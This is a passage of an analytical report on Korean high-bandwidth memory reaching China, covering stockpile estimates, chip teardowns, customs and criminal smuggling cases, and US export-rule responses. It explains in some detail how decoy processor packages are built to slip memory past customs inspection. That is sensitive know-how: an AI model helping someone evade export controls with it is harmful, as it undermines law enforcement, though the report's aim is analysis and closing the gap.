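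The SemiAnalysis articles also contain mistakes about public facts. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the December 2024 rule covered memory "more advanced than HBM2E". The rule also covers HBM2E itself. If it didn't, CoAsia could have sold its HBM2E in China openly, without a decoy. The mistake therefore doesn't undermine their account of the route, but it is a reason to check their other details.

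The firm also had a stake in the matter, since it sells research on the chip industry and had argued in the September article that no HBM should reach China. Its belief that its disclosure had stopped the trade was plausible, but it also made the firm look good.

### The stockpile of 13 million stacks

Most of the Korean memory that reached China probably arrived before the ban took effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. The table breaks down the estimate; its figures of 4.4 million and 1.6 million stacks were calculated by subtraction.

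| Source | When | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, directly | Before the announcement on 2 December 2024 | 4.4 million |
| Samsung, directly | Between the announcement and enforcement on 31 December | 7 million |
| Other suppliers and routes | Not specified | 1.6 million |

AI Frontiers divided the same 13 million stacks differently, with 6 million bought from Samsung before the announcement and 7 million after it. It appears to attribute all of them to Samsung, including those that Patel and colleagues attributed to others.

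The figure of 7 million stacks in one month is the most striking and perhaps the least certain. Patel and colleagues placed these sales in the gap between announcement and enforcement, but also wrote that Samsung had exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". A quarterly figure would not separate December from October and November, when Chinese buyers already had reason to hurry because, according to AI Frontiers, US officials had been signalling the controls for nine months. If some of the stacks arrived in the autumn, the total would stay the same, but the four-week delay in enforcement would have mattered less.

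These sales were stockpiling, not diversion of the kind the decoy route involved. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the new rule until 31 December (BIS, 2024), so a Chinese company that bought a million stacks in that period had no need to hide them beside a decoy processor.

Different rules applied to supplying Huawei, which was already on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung sold to Chinese customers who then "funneled this inventory to Huawei". Those transfers could have broken the rules even though the original sales did not. Samsung's liability would depend on whether it knew where the memory was going, and the estimate contains no evidence about that.

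It is also unclear how long the stockpile lasted. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend accelerators shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, these accelerators would have needed about 8 million stacks. That would leave about 5 million, yet the analysts expected China to run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025. Other Chinese chip designers may have used the rest, and packaging failures would have destroyed some. But a few million stacks could have remained in storage, which makes any Korean memory found in a Huawei product harder to interpret.

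### What was inside the Ascend 910C

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the components, opened several Huawei Ascend 910Cs in 2025. It found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A longer copy of the article, posted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, identified the memory as HBM2E and reported that the Samsung and SK hynix parts came from different samples.

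TechInsights' teardown of the 910C is the firmest physical evidence that Korean memory ended up in Huawei's accelerators. An examiner can remove the top of a package, photograph the silicon under a microscope and compare its layout and markings with known parts, without relying on a broker's word or a company's accounts. TechInsights published its conclusion under its own name, so another laboratory could buy a 910C and check it.

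A die's layout identifies its maker but does not show when it was made, because every die of the same design looks alike. Markings on a die often give the year of the design, which may be several years before the year of manufacture. An HBM2E stack in a 910C opened in 2025 could date from any of the previous five years. Its silicon would look the same whether it reached China in an ordinary shipment before the ban or beside one of Faraday's 16-nanometre dies after it.

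The SK hynix stack probably did not come through CoAsia, which distributed Samsung's memory. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'* reported that the findings pointed to stockpiled foreign parts. Stockpiling is the simplest explanation, since Chinese companies had bought millions of stacks while they still could, but the teardown cannot confirm it.

A few samples are also weak evidence about Huawei's production as a whole. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one. Even if examiners had opened five accelerators chosen at random and found TSMC dies in all five, nearly half of Huawei's accelerators could still have had dies from elsewhere. Accelerators bought together may come from the same batch, which would make five samples even less informative.

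### TSMC's dies and what followed

A year earlier, a teardown had much more serious consequences for a foreign supplier, TSMC. The company had stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the United States tightened its controls in 2020. In October 2024, the Commerce Department asked TSMC whether it was making smartphone or AI chips for Huawei (Fortune, 2024). Officials may also have wanted to know whether TSMC had checked its customers carefully enough to stop Huawei from buying through an intermediary. TSMC said it would investigate if it had reason to suspect a problem.

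Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B processor in one of Huawei's best accelerators. The article relied on people who knew about the teardown, because TechInsights had not published its report.

Attention turned to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer and TSMC customer. Patel and colleagues later wrote that Huawei had used Sophgo to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers. According to Asia Times, Sophgo said on 27 October that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had given TSMC a detailed report of its own investigation.

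The United States then ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, 서 wrote. BIS introduced its presumption about advanced chips in January 2025. Chuang and Hsiao wrote in *TSMC reportedly under US investigation over Huawei; Taiwan pushes back on speculation* that by April the Commerce Department was reportedly considering a fine of up to $1 billion. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", as though officials had already decided. They also called this twice what TSMC had "profited", but their $500 million figure was for the value of the wafers, not TSMC's profit.

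The alleged method resembles the November smuggler's, because in both cases a chip design firm gives a foreign manufacturer an ordinary reason to fill an order. But processor dies are much easier to trace than memory. A foundry makes each processor to one customer's design, so once a laboratory has photographed a die, the foundry can match it to a design in its files and see who ordered it. Samsung sells the same HBM2E stack to many customers, so the design alone does not reveal who bought it.

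### The view in early 2026 and the November report

In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported SemiAnalysis's judgement that the leak of packaged HBM "has now been contained". TechRadar later described this as AI Frontiers' own view that the breach was apparently contained. AI Frontiers cited no new evidence, only the return to normal revenues that Patel and colleagues had described five months earlier. It still thought others would probably divert HBM in similar ways, or were already doing so, because smuggling of AI accelerators seemed widespread and BIS was short of resources. It urged the government to act.

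The November report does not contradict the narrow claim about CoAsia and Faraday. The retellings contain no accusation that either company took part in the new trade, and the smuggler says his own firm orders HBM3E, not Samsung's older memory. The memory trade could have stopped in 2025 and started again with different people. The price rise the broker described would have been a reason to restart it, and BIS had not closed the exclusion for packages in the meantime.

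SemiAnalysis's method would probably have missed the new route, because a private design firm doesn't have to publish its revenue. Faraday did, as a listed company, and its revenue more than doubled in a quarter. An order of 10,000 stacks at $1,000 each would total $10 million, which is less than a tenth of Faraday's extra revenue in early 2025 and would barely show in the accounts of Samsung, SK hynix or a large packaging company.

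## What customs, court and investigation records show

Unlike outside analysts, government investigators can open packages, seize phones and demand bank records. They also usually have to name the people they accuse. South Korea and the United States have announced a series of export cases since 2025. None of the cases described here involves HBM on a decoy processor, but they show how other smugglers worked and what exposed them.

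### The Korean customs figures

In July 2026, the Korea Customs Service announced that it had found trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May (오, 2026, *관세청, 7703억 규모 무역안보 침해 범죄 적발...5개월 만에 최대*). The five-month total was already a record, exceeding the 655.6 billion won for all of 2025. The Decoder repeated the new total, as about $560 million, in its November article on Huawei's customers.

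Most of that figure concerns foreign goods that exporters passed off as Korean, though a reader who saw it in an article about Huawei could easily take it for a measure of chip smuggling. Herald Business' *Agency cites transnational crime busts, economic safety net as key achievements* describes the main scheme, in which companies imported aluminium cable, relabelled it as Korean and sold it to the United States. The Korea Times (2026) explained that they did this to avoid American tariffs.

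The published figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

| Period | Violations counted | Value (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2025 | All trade-security violations | 655.6 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | All (67 cases) | about 1,200 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | Foreign goods passed off as Korean | 949.4 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | Strategic goods | 258.1 |
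| January to May 2026 | All | 770.3 |
| January to May 2026 | Foreign goods passed off as Korean (20 cases) | 527.3 |
| January to May 2026 | Strategic goods | 243.0 |
| January to August 2026 | Strategic goods | 819.9 |

The January-to-May figure for strategic goods, about a third of the total, comes from the law firm Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). Some coverage gave chips as an example of these goods, and Herald Business named drones and their parts, but neither they nor Yoon & Yang mentioned HBM. Yoon & Yang wrote mainly about Russia, and South Korea has raised the number of goods that need a special permit for Russia from 57 in 2022 to 1,402.

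The August figure is more than three times the May figure. It comes from the newspaper 서울신문's *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급”* (2026), which reports data that the lawmaker Kim Do-eup publicised in October. Customs may have found another 577 billion won of illegal exports over the summer, perhaps in a few very large cases, or the two counts may follow different rules. The newspaper reported 136 cases in five years, averaging about 9 billion won each, and mentioned goods diverted to Russia.

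South Korea has put more people on this work. Yoon & Yang describe a task force that the customs service set up in February 2025, investigation units added that December at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices, and a permanent division in place since February 2026. Some of the rise in violations is probably due to more searching. But specialists are still scarce. 서울신문 reports that only three staff are seconded to customs offices to help with strategic goods.

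South Korea may not list HBM as a strategic good, so a decoy shipment might not appear in the strategic-goods figures even if customs found it. The lack of a known HBM case in those figures is therefore only slight evidence against the smuggler's account.

### US criminal cases

US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia's AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware listed some of them in an article about the server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department's announcements describe each scheme in more detail, although many of those details are still allegations.

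In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025, and the Justice Department made the case public that December. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China. The smuggling offence carries up to ten years in prison.

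In the same investigation, prosecutors charged two other men, who had not pleaded guilty when the department announced the case. Prosecutors alleged a more elaborate method, in which buyers in the United States claimed that the accelerators were for American customers or customers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

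A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia accelerators to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they used a Tampa company with "Realtor" in its name that did no property business, and exported 400 A100 accelerators in two shipments. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The indictment also describes $3.89 million in transfers from China. Prosecutors identified two of the four as Chinese citizens, though Tom's Hardware called them "four Americans". It also wrote that they faced up to 200 years in prison, but that total adds up the maximum sentences on every count and is a poor guide to the sentence a judge would impose.

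In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people who ran a company called ALX Solutions. The complaint alleges that they sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, places that smugglers often use to hide deliveries to China. Companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the supposed buyers, paid for the goods. One Chinese company paid $1 million in January 2024. For one large order, the paperwork named a customer in Singapore, but a US official there could not find the company at its stated address.

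The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including one of the company's founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia accelerators to China. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Workers allegedly repacked the real servers in unmarked boxes and set up thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

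BIS also imposes civil penalties. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal shipments of chip technology to China. Sixty percent of that came from a settlement announced in February 2026, in which Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary without a licence.

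The Applied Materials case is relevant to the decoy route because BIS treated the machines as exports to China even though the company did part of the assembly in South Korea. But the machines were the same product before and after their stop in South Korea, so the case does not settle how BIS would treat memory bonded to a decoy in Taiwan.

### Megaspeed and Prince Group

Some of the largest allegations concern Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It has imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including many recent Blackwell accelerators, according to a Bloomberg analysis of customs data reported by DIGITIMES. It rents out computing capacity outside China, including to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allow. US officials were examining who really owned Megaspeed and whether anyone had moved accelerators into China without a licence.

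Megaspeed and Nvidia both denied wrongdoing. Nvidia said repeated visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no sign of diversion. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that it had not established any violations, and authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia said their reviews were continuing.

The import figure shows that Megaspeed bought a lot of hardware, but customs data would look the same whether the accelerators stayed in its data centres or later went to China. Site visits are better evidence if the inspector checks serial numbers and runs the machines, because a simple count of servers could include replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment.

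The allegations became more serious in autumn 2026. *젠슨 황 불륜 시인에 엔비디아 '리더십 리스크' 부각…반도체 수출 통제도 우려* (박, 2026) described suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes that she is a Chinese asset. In December, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but the hearing did not settle whether any had gone through Megaspeed, 장 reported.

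Separately, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had worked for at least two years to obtain advanced Nvidia chips in breach of US controls. Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, allegedly acted as an intermediary. Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, summarised the report in a television interview and said that China had denied the allegations, according to EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026).

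Bong called Prince Group a criminal organisation. The United States imposed sanctions on the group in October 2025 over alleged online fraud, which the group denied. The fraud case does not show that the group dealt in chips, but a business that can move large sums secretly across borders would be useful to a chip buyer. If the allegation is true, some smugglers have a customer who cares much less about price than an ordinary company.

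Tom's Hardware also mentioned a December 2025 accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell accelerators through phoney data centres. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to support the claim and called such a scheme far-fetched.

### How the methods differ

In most of these cases, someone made a false statement about the goods, the buyer or the destination. Investigators can check such a statement against the facts, but the decoy processor is meant to make the description on the export papers true.

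| Scheme | What is false or hidden | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled aluminium cable | The country of origin | Import and factory records |
| Houston (pleas and charges) | The type of goods and the final customer | Opening the box and checking the chips |
| ALX Solutions (charges) | The real customer | A visit to the buyer's address, or the payments |
| Super Micro (charges) | The final customer and the missing servers | Switching on the servers at the declared site |
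| Decoy processor (as reported) | The reason for making the package | Messages, payments, or a workshop removing the memory |

A customs officer who opened one of the relabelled boxes in the Houston case would find an H100, although the papers list generic computer parts. The officer could identify it from the circuit board or the chip beneath the cooler, and the mismatch would be enough to hold the shipment and start an investigation.

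An officer who opens a decoy shipment finds a package that contains a processor. The papers may state its speed correctly, and a laboratory test would confirm that it is well below the US limits. An X-ray or removing the lid would reveal the HBM, but a legitimate product also has HBM next to a processor. The officer therefore cannot tell from opening the box whether processing is the package's dominant function.

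A visit to the buyer's address can expose a company that exists only on paper, but a working design firm like the one TechRadar described can have an office, drawings and a supplier's invoice for every part, so it can pass many of the usual checks without lying.

Lee Jong-wook, the head of South Korea's customs service, told parliament in October that the service had found about 580 billion won of relabelling fraud in 2026 and had stopped most of it before export, according to 김 (2026), in *관세청장 "원산지 세탁 올해 5800억 적발…대부분 수출 전 차단"*. Customs could check the cable's new label against its import records, because the cable had entered South Korea as a foreign product. A decoy package has no such earlier record. The stacks may appear in the packaging house's import papers, but they are listed as parts for a processor, which is where they ended up.

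The price is harder to disguise. A package with eight HBM3E stacks at an assumed $1,000 each contains $8,000 worth of memory. If the exporter declares it as a $50 server processor, customs can prove from the memory invoices that the value is false. If the exporter declares the full value, the papers describe an expensive processor with very little computing power. A customs service could search its records for that combination, provided exporters have to state both price and speed. Standard customs codes record the type of chip but not its speed.

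The decoy method also protects only part of the route. Couriers who take packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in their luggage rely on ordinary concealment, which a search could expose. Mainland customs officers have the best chance of finding the goods, but they have little reason to tell Washington, because they enforce Chinese tax and import rules and have no duty to enforce an American export control that their government opposes.

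US investigators would probably have to start with people and money, because the package itself doesn't show its purpose. Payments from China helped expose the Houston scheme and appear in the complaint against ALX Solutions. Millions of dollars from Shenzhen brokers could similarly expose a design firm that sells worthless processors. Evidence of purpose could also come from a former employee, a message about removing the memory, or a packaging house that found an order odd.

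### Why few prosecutions are weak evidence of little smuggling

The accelerator trade suggests how much smuggling can go unprosecuted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At an assumed $30,000 per H100 equivalent, the central estimate is worth about $20 billion. The $160 million in the Houston case is less than 1 percent of that total. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would be about an eighth of it, even if every server had reached China, which prosecutors did not allege.

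Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain and draws partly on the same reported cases. But even at the low end of its range, the goods would be worth $8.7 billion, more than fifty times the amount in the Houston case.

The number of cases is an even worse guide to how common a method is when the method is harder to detect. Suppose that 20 firms use decoy processors and that each has a 5 percent chance of facing public charges in a given year. The chance that none is charged that year is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. If each firm's chance were 20 percent, the chance of a year without a case would be only about 1 percent, and the absence of a decoy case would be good evidence that far fewer than 20 firms were involved. Nobody has published an estimate of the real chance, but an officer who cannot identify the violation by opening the box will catch fewer people.

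Prosecutors may have brought no cases because the smuggler in The Information's report had only a few imitators, or because the packages complied with the rules and there was nothing to charge. The absence of cases is therefore not evidence that the trade is large, either.

Investigations also take time, and prosecutors often keep a case sealed while they look for other people involved. The shipments in the Houston case began in October 2024 and became public 14 months later. If smugglers began sending HBM3E on decoy processors in early 2026, when rising prices may first have made it profitable, a case that took as long would become public in spring 2027.

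## How companies and governments have responded

Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, according to Stan. SK hynix said it follows American and Korean export controls and has not supplied Huawei since US restrictions took effect in 2020, 서 reported. In the reported answers, neither company addressed whether its memory is reaching China on decoy processors.

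### What the companies' statements leave open

Both statements could be true even if everything the smuggler said is too. A maker's sale of HBM to a design firm outside China is lawful even if the firm later ships the memory to Hong Kong on a decoy, as long as the maker had no reason to suspect the plan.

SK hynix's statement about Huawei is more specific, but it covers only the company's own sales. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find memory themselves, and brokers in Shenzhen sell to those customers. SK hynix's memory could therefore have gone into Huawei's accelerators even if the two companies have had no dealings for six years. TechInsights found SK hynix memory in an Ascend 910C in 2025, though it may have come from an old stockpile.

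Another gap is that when a company says it complies, it may mean only the orders it ships itself, not its distributors' sales. When SemiAnalysis described the Faraday route in 2025, it traced the memory to Samsung's distributor, CoAsia, not to a direct sale by Samsung. Samsung and SK hynix could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying whether their distributors must name the final buyer, and whether they have ever cut off a design firm because of where its chips went.

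Companies have reasons not to discuss their checks publicly. A detailed account would help smugglers prepare for the checks. A company that admits it had doubts about a customer also gives investigators evidence of what it knew, which often decides whether a sale needed a licence.

### The scrutiny the makers could face

US officials may investigate both companies if their memory turns up in Chinese accelerators, even if neither sold it to China, according to 한's summary of The Information's report. TSMC faced a similar investigation in 2024, after a teardown revealed its silicon in a Huawei product.

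BIS would probably start by asking for sales records. The industry standard for HBM lets a working stack report its serial number and date of manufacture, so a maker with good records could match a stack from a Huawei accelerator to an order. If several stacks led back to one small design firm, investigators would want to know what the maker had asked that firm before selling to it.

A fine might not hurt Samsung or SK hynix much. The highest civil penalty under US export law is normally about twice the value of the transaction, which would be $20 million for 10,000 stacks at an assumed $1,000 each. Restrictions on future business would cost more. Washington ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, but Samsung and SK hynix already need a licence to sell HBM there, so a similar order would have to cover something else, such as sales through distributors. Both companies also run memory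 factories in China that depend on American equipment, which gives US officials another way to put pressure on them.

### What governments have said about the HBM route

BIS does not appear to have commented publicly on the decoy route. It announced a new chip rule in mid-November, two weeks after The Information's report, but its statement dealt with remote access to data centres and did not mention HBM (BIS, 2026).

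서's article quotes SK hynix but nobody from South Korea's trade ministry or customs service. It is unclear whether either agency has commented since, or whether members of Congress or officials in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Beijing have.

Several of these governments would have reasons to keep quiet, so their silence would be weak evidence about whether the route exists. If Seoul confirmed it, it would invite American pressure on two of the country's largest exporters over goods that South Korea may not list as strategic. Taiwan has required permits for exports to Huawei since June 2025, so an official who confirmed that Taiwanese packaging companies were involved would have to say whether anyone had broken Taiwan's own law. Hong Kong's government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. Beijing opposes the American controls and has an interest in the memory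 arriving.

### The wider tightening

Washington has tightened its chip controls since the HBM report, but mainly because of Nvidia. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and has since returned. Huang has admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. The rule was already in preparation before the scandal, and the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

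The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. The control covers everything in entry 3A090 except paragraph c, which covers HBM. It does not help against decoys, since their owners argue that the packages fall outside 3A090 altogether.

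The rule also requires licences for advanced computing goods going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. Some of the decoy packaging is reportedly done in Southeast Asia. If the licence requirement extends to loose HBM, a Korean maker would need a licence to supply a packaging house in Malaysia, and smugglers would have a reason to move the work to Taiwan or South Korea.

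A third change could incidentally hinder some decoys. Until November, foundries and packaging houses could often use a transistor count to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip needs a licence, and a decoy easily passes that test. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, they can no longer do this if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, the five newly added countries or certain other places. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

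Those designers now need "approved" or "authorised" status under BIS's scheme. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that they must attest that their chips fall below the performance limit. A decoy's designer could do that truthfully, but would first have to give officials a name and other information. BIS has postponed a stricter rule until the end of 2026. After that, authorised designers will keep their status for only 180 days after applying for full approval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

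A smuggler can avoid all of this by using an older manufacturing process for the decoy. A design firm in South Korea or Taiwan with no Chinese parent can still rely on the transistor count. A Korean firm is plausible because the smuggler has a background in the Korean chip industry. 이 reported that six of the 24 packaging companies whose transistor counts BIS accepts are Korean.

The effect on ordinary business was immediate. Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they were suspending some shipments until US licences came through, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung's suspension covered processors it makes to other companies' designs, not its memory. The customers included ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip business. The suspension also threatened phone chips, because their designers had used the same exemption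 to show that the chips were not for AI.

According to 장, Nikkei Asia reported on 2 December that export-control reviews had in effect stopped all of Nvidia's own shipments too, and that the company had to restart the approval process. Customers waiting for deliveries to the newly restricted parts of Southeast Asia could not reapply for the time being. In late November, the Commerce Department also blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

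On 3 December, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee for three hours. He retreated from his earlier denials of smuggling and promised stronger internal controls. Some of the blame has shifted to the Commerce Department, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due to testify to the committee in private on 17 December. House Democrats have separately requested records to find out whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

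Bong Young-shik of Yonsei University said in the interview reported by EconoTimes that officials are also discussing whether to hold chip companies responsible for illegal exports, as banks are for handling illicit money. He said the Treasury wanted Nvidia to account for what happened, while the Commerce Department and President Trump preferred flexibility over sales to China. His account fits a statement by BIS, a Commerce agency, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule.

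Memory makers could eventually face liability like that of banks, which must know their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Banks can keep monitoring because the money stays in accounts, whereas a memory maker normally can't track a stack once the packaging house has it. A law based on the bank rules would have to specify how far down the supply chain the maker must monitor.

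### Warning signs for packaging houses

AI Frontiers has urged BIS to issue red-flag guidance, according to TechRadar. In US export practice, a red flag is a circumstance that should prompt a company to ask questions before it ships. A company that ignores one has trouble claiming later that it didn't know what its customer was doing.

A packaging house is well placed to notice a decoy because it has the drawings. The processor may lack the circuits to exchange data with HBM, or may be far too slow to use eight stacks. The customer may ask for solder that melts at a low temperature, or leave out the usual resin. A smuggler also has no use for a test of the processor, so the order may omit the testing of the finished package that real customers want.

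Such guidance would place little burden on honest companies, though it would cause some false alarms, because chip designers often order trial packages with dummy processors to test how the parts behave when heated. They can usually run these tests with dummy or rejected memory, however, so an order for thousands of working stacks would still stand out.

A careful smuggler could give the decoy a working memory connection, order ordinary solder and resin, and pay for a test. The processor would then cost more to design, and the workshop in Shenzhen would probably break more stacks. Guidance would help most against packaging houses that prefer not to ask what they are making, though it would do nothing about those that already know. BIS could issue it without changing the control list.

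### A memory test for every package

BIS could instead end the exclusion for packages and require a licence for China whenever a package contains HBM above the density limit. Nobody would then have to decide whether processing is the package's dominant function. A customs officer could X-ray a package, see the stacks and ask for the licence. The change would also bring foreign-made decoys into entry 3A090, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to them.

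If BIS divided the memory's data rate by the area of the whole package, a package 50 mm square (2,500 mm²) could carry 5,000 GB/s and stay within the limit of 2 GB/s per mm². Four HBM3E stacks deliver 4,800 GB/s, so they would pass. To catch them, BIS would have to apply the test to each stack separately, as if it were not mounted in a package.

The most powerful AI accelerators already need a licence, so the new burden would fall on weaker products that contain HBM. These include some network equipment, some processors for scientific computing, and programmable chips, which engineers can reconfigure for different tasks. BIS could exempt established designers, as it did for shipments of slower memory to packaging sites.

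For everyone else, evidence of real sales would help to separate products from decoys. Under a policy BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, companies applying to sell certain AI chips to China must already state how many units they have shipped in the United States. A smuggler making processors that no data centre would buy would struggle to show real sales in any country.

Delays are the main risk for legitimate companies. An industry source quoted in the Financial Times expected Washington to license consumer phone chips under the November rule, but thought the wait could still disrupt production considerably. Phone chips do not use HBM, so a test based on memory would affect far fewer products.

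Smugglers could respond by sending packages to a country where no licence is needed and having couriers carry them on from there, or by lying on the export papers. Smugglers can already use both methods with loose HBM, so a decoy would no longer offer any advantage.

### A limit on bandwidth relative to processing power

A narrower rule would control only packages with far more memory bandwidth than their processors need:

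Ratio = memory bandwidth in GB/s / TPP

An H100 has a ratio of about 3,000 / 15,800, or 0.19. The hypothetical decoy described earlier, with a TPP of 80 and eight HBM3E stacks, has a ratio of 9,600 / 80, or 120, which is more than 600 times as high.

The US government has restricted chip sales on the basis of memory bandwidth before. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a US government licence to sell China its H20, a weakened AI chip with fast memory, or any other Nvidia chip with as much memory bandwidth. The requirement applied only to Nvidia.

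The limit is hard to set because some legitimate processors also have high ratios. Fujitsu's A64FX, which runs Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, performs about 2.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 173. Its memory delivers 1,024 GB/s, so its ratio is about 5.9. This design suits scientific programs, which often do little arithmetic on each number they read.

A smuggler could also lower the ratio by using a faster processor. The existing limits in 3A090 don't cover processors with a TPP below 1,600. The table shows how many HBM3E stacks such a processor could carry while also staying within the new limit.

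| Highest ratio allowed | HBM3E stacks beside a processor just under TPP 1,600 | Fujitsu A64FX |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | Allowed |
| 5 | 6 | Needs a licence |
| 2 | 2 | Needs a licence |
| 1 | 1 | Needs a licence |
| 0.5 | None | Needs a licence |

A limit loose enough for the A64FX would do little to stop a smuggler willing to pay for a moderately fast processor. A limit of 0.5 would stop him, but it would also catch most other slow processors with HBM and be nearly the same as a memory test for every package.

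A limit in between would at least make smuggling more expensive. With a limit of 1, each stack would need its own processor with a TPP of 1,200, or 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would add the price of a real chip to every stack. Smugglers, who now gain nothing by exaggerating a decoy's speed, would have a reason to do so under a ratio, but a laboratory could catch them by running the chip.

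### Checks by the memory makers

Samsung and SK hynix could act without a new rule. Before selling HBM to a small design firm, they could ask for the processor's datasheet, the names of its customers and the number of packages sold. An order for 10,000 stacks should produce 1,250 packages with eight stacks each. The memory maker could ask to see some of them running and check the serial numbers of their stacks against its own records. A decoy firm would have no working packages to show, because its stacks would be in Shenzhen, detached from the processors.

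Such checks would cost memory makers little during the current shortage, because if they refuse one buyer, they can sell the stack to another. New companies would suffer most, because a start-up needs memory for its first product before it has any customers. Some designers would hesitate to tell Samsung who buys their chips, because Samsung also designs and manufactures processors. An outside auditor could hold the information instead.

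Smugglers could invent customers or keep a few working machines to show inspectors, much as the Super Micro defendants allegedly used replica servers. Serial numbers would make this harder, because the same stack cannot be in both a demonstration machine and a Huawei accelerator. A smuggler could also buy from a distributor, or from an honest designer with leftover memory, so the checks would have to follow the memory through resale. The makers would have little reason to do that much work unless the law made them responsible for the result.

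Of these measures, a memory test on each stack would be the most effective against decoys, because it depends on something an inspector can see. Guidance for packaging houses would be quicker and could come first. Anyone who wants the HBM gap closed can ask for that in comments on the November rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

### Whether the gap is worth closing

The case for repairing the export controls starts with the price of smuggled memory. If a stack costs $4,000 in Shenzhen and about $1,000 elsewhere, a Chinese company pays about $24,000 extra for the memory in an accelerator with eight stacks. For 100,000 accelerators, that is about $2.4 billion that it cannot spend on more computing power. A company planning a large data centre also needs thousands of matching stacks on a schedule, which is hard to arrange through couriers with suitcases. Controls that smugglers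 sometimes evade can therefore still slow Chinese AI, but the effect will shrink as more smugglers learn the method.

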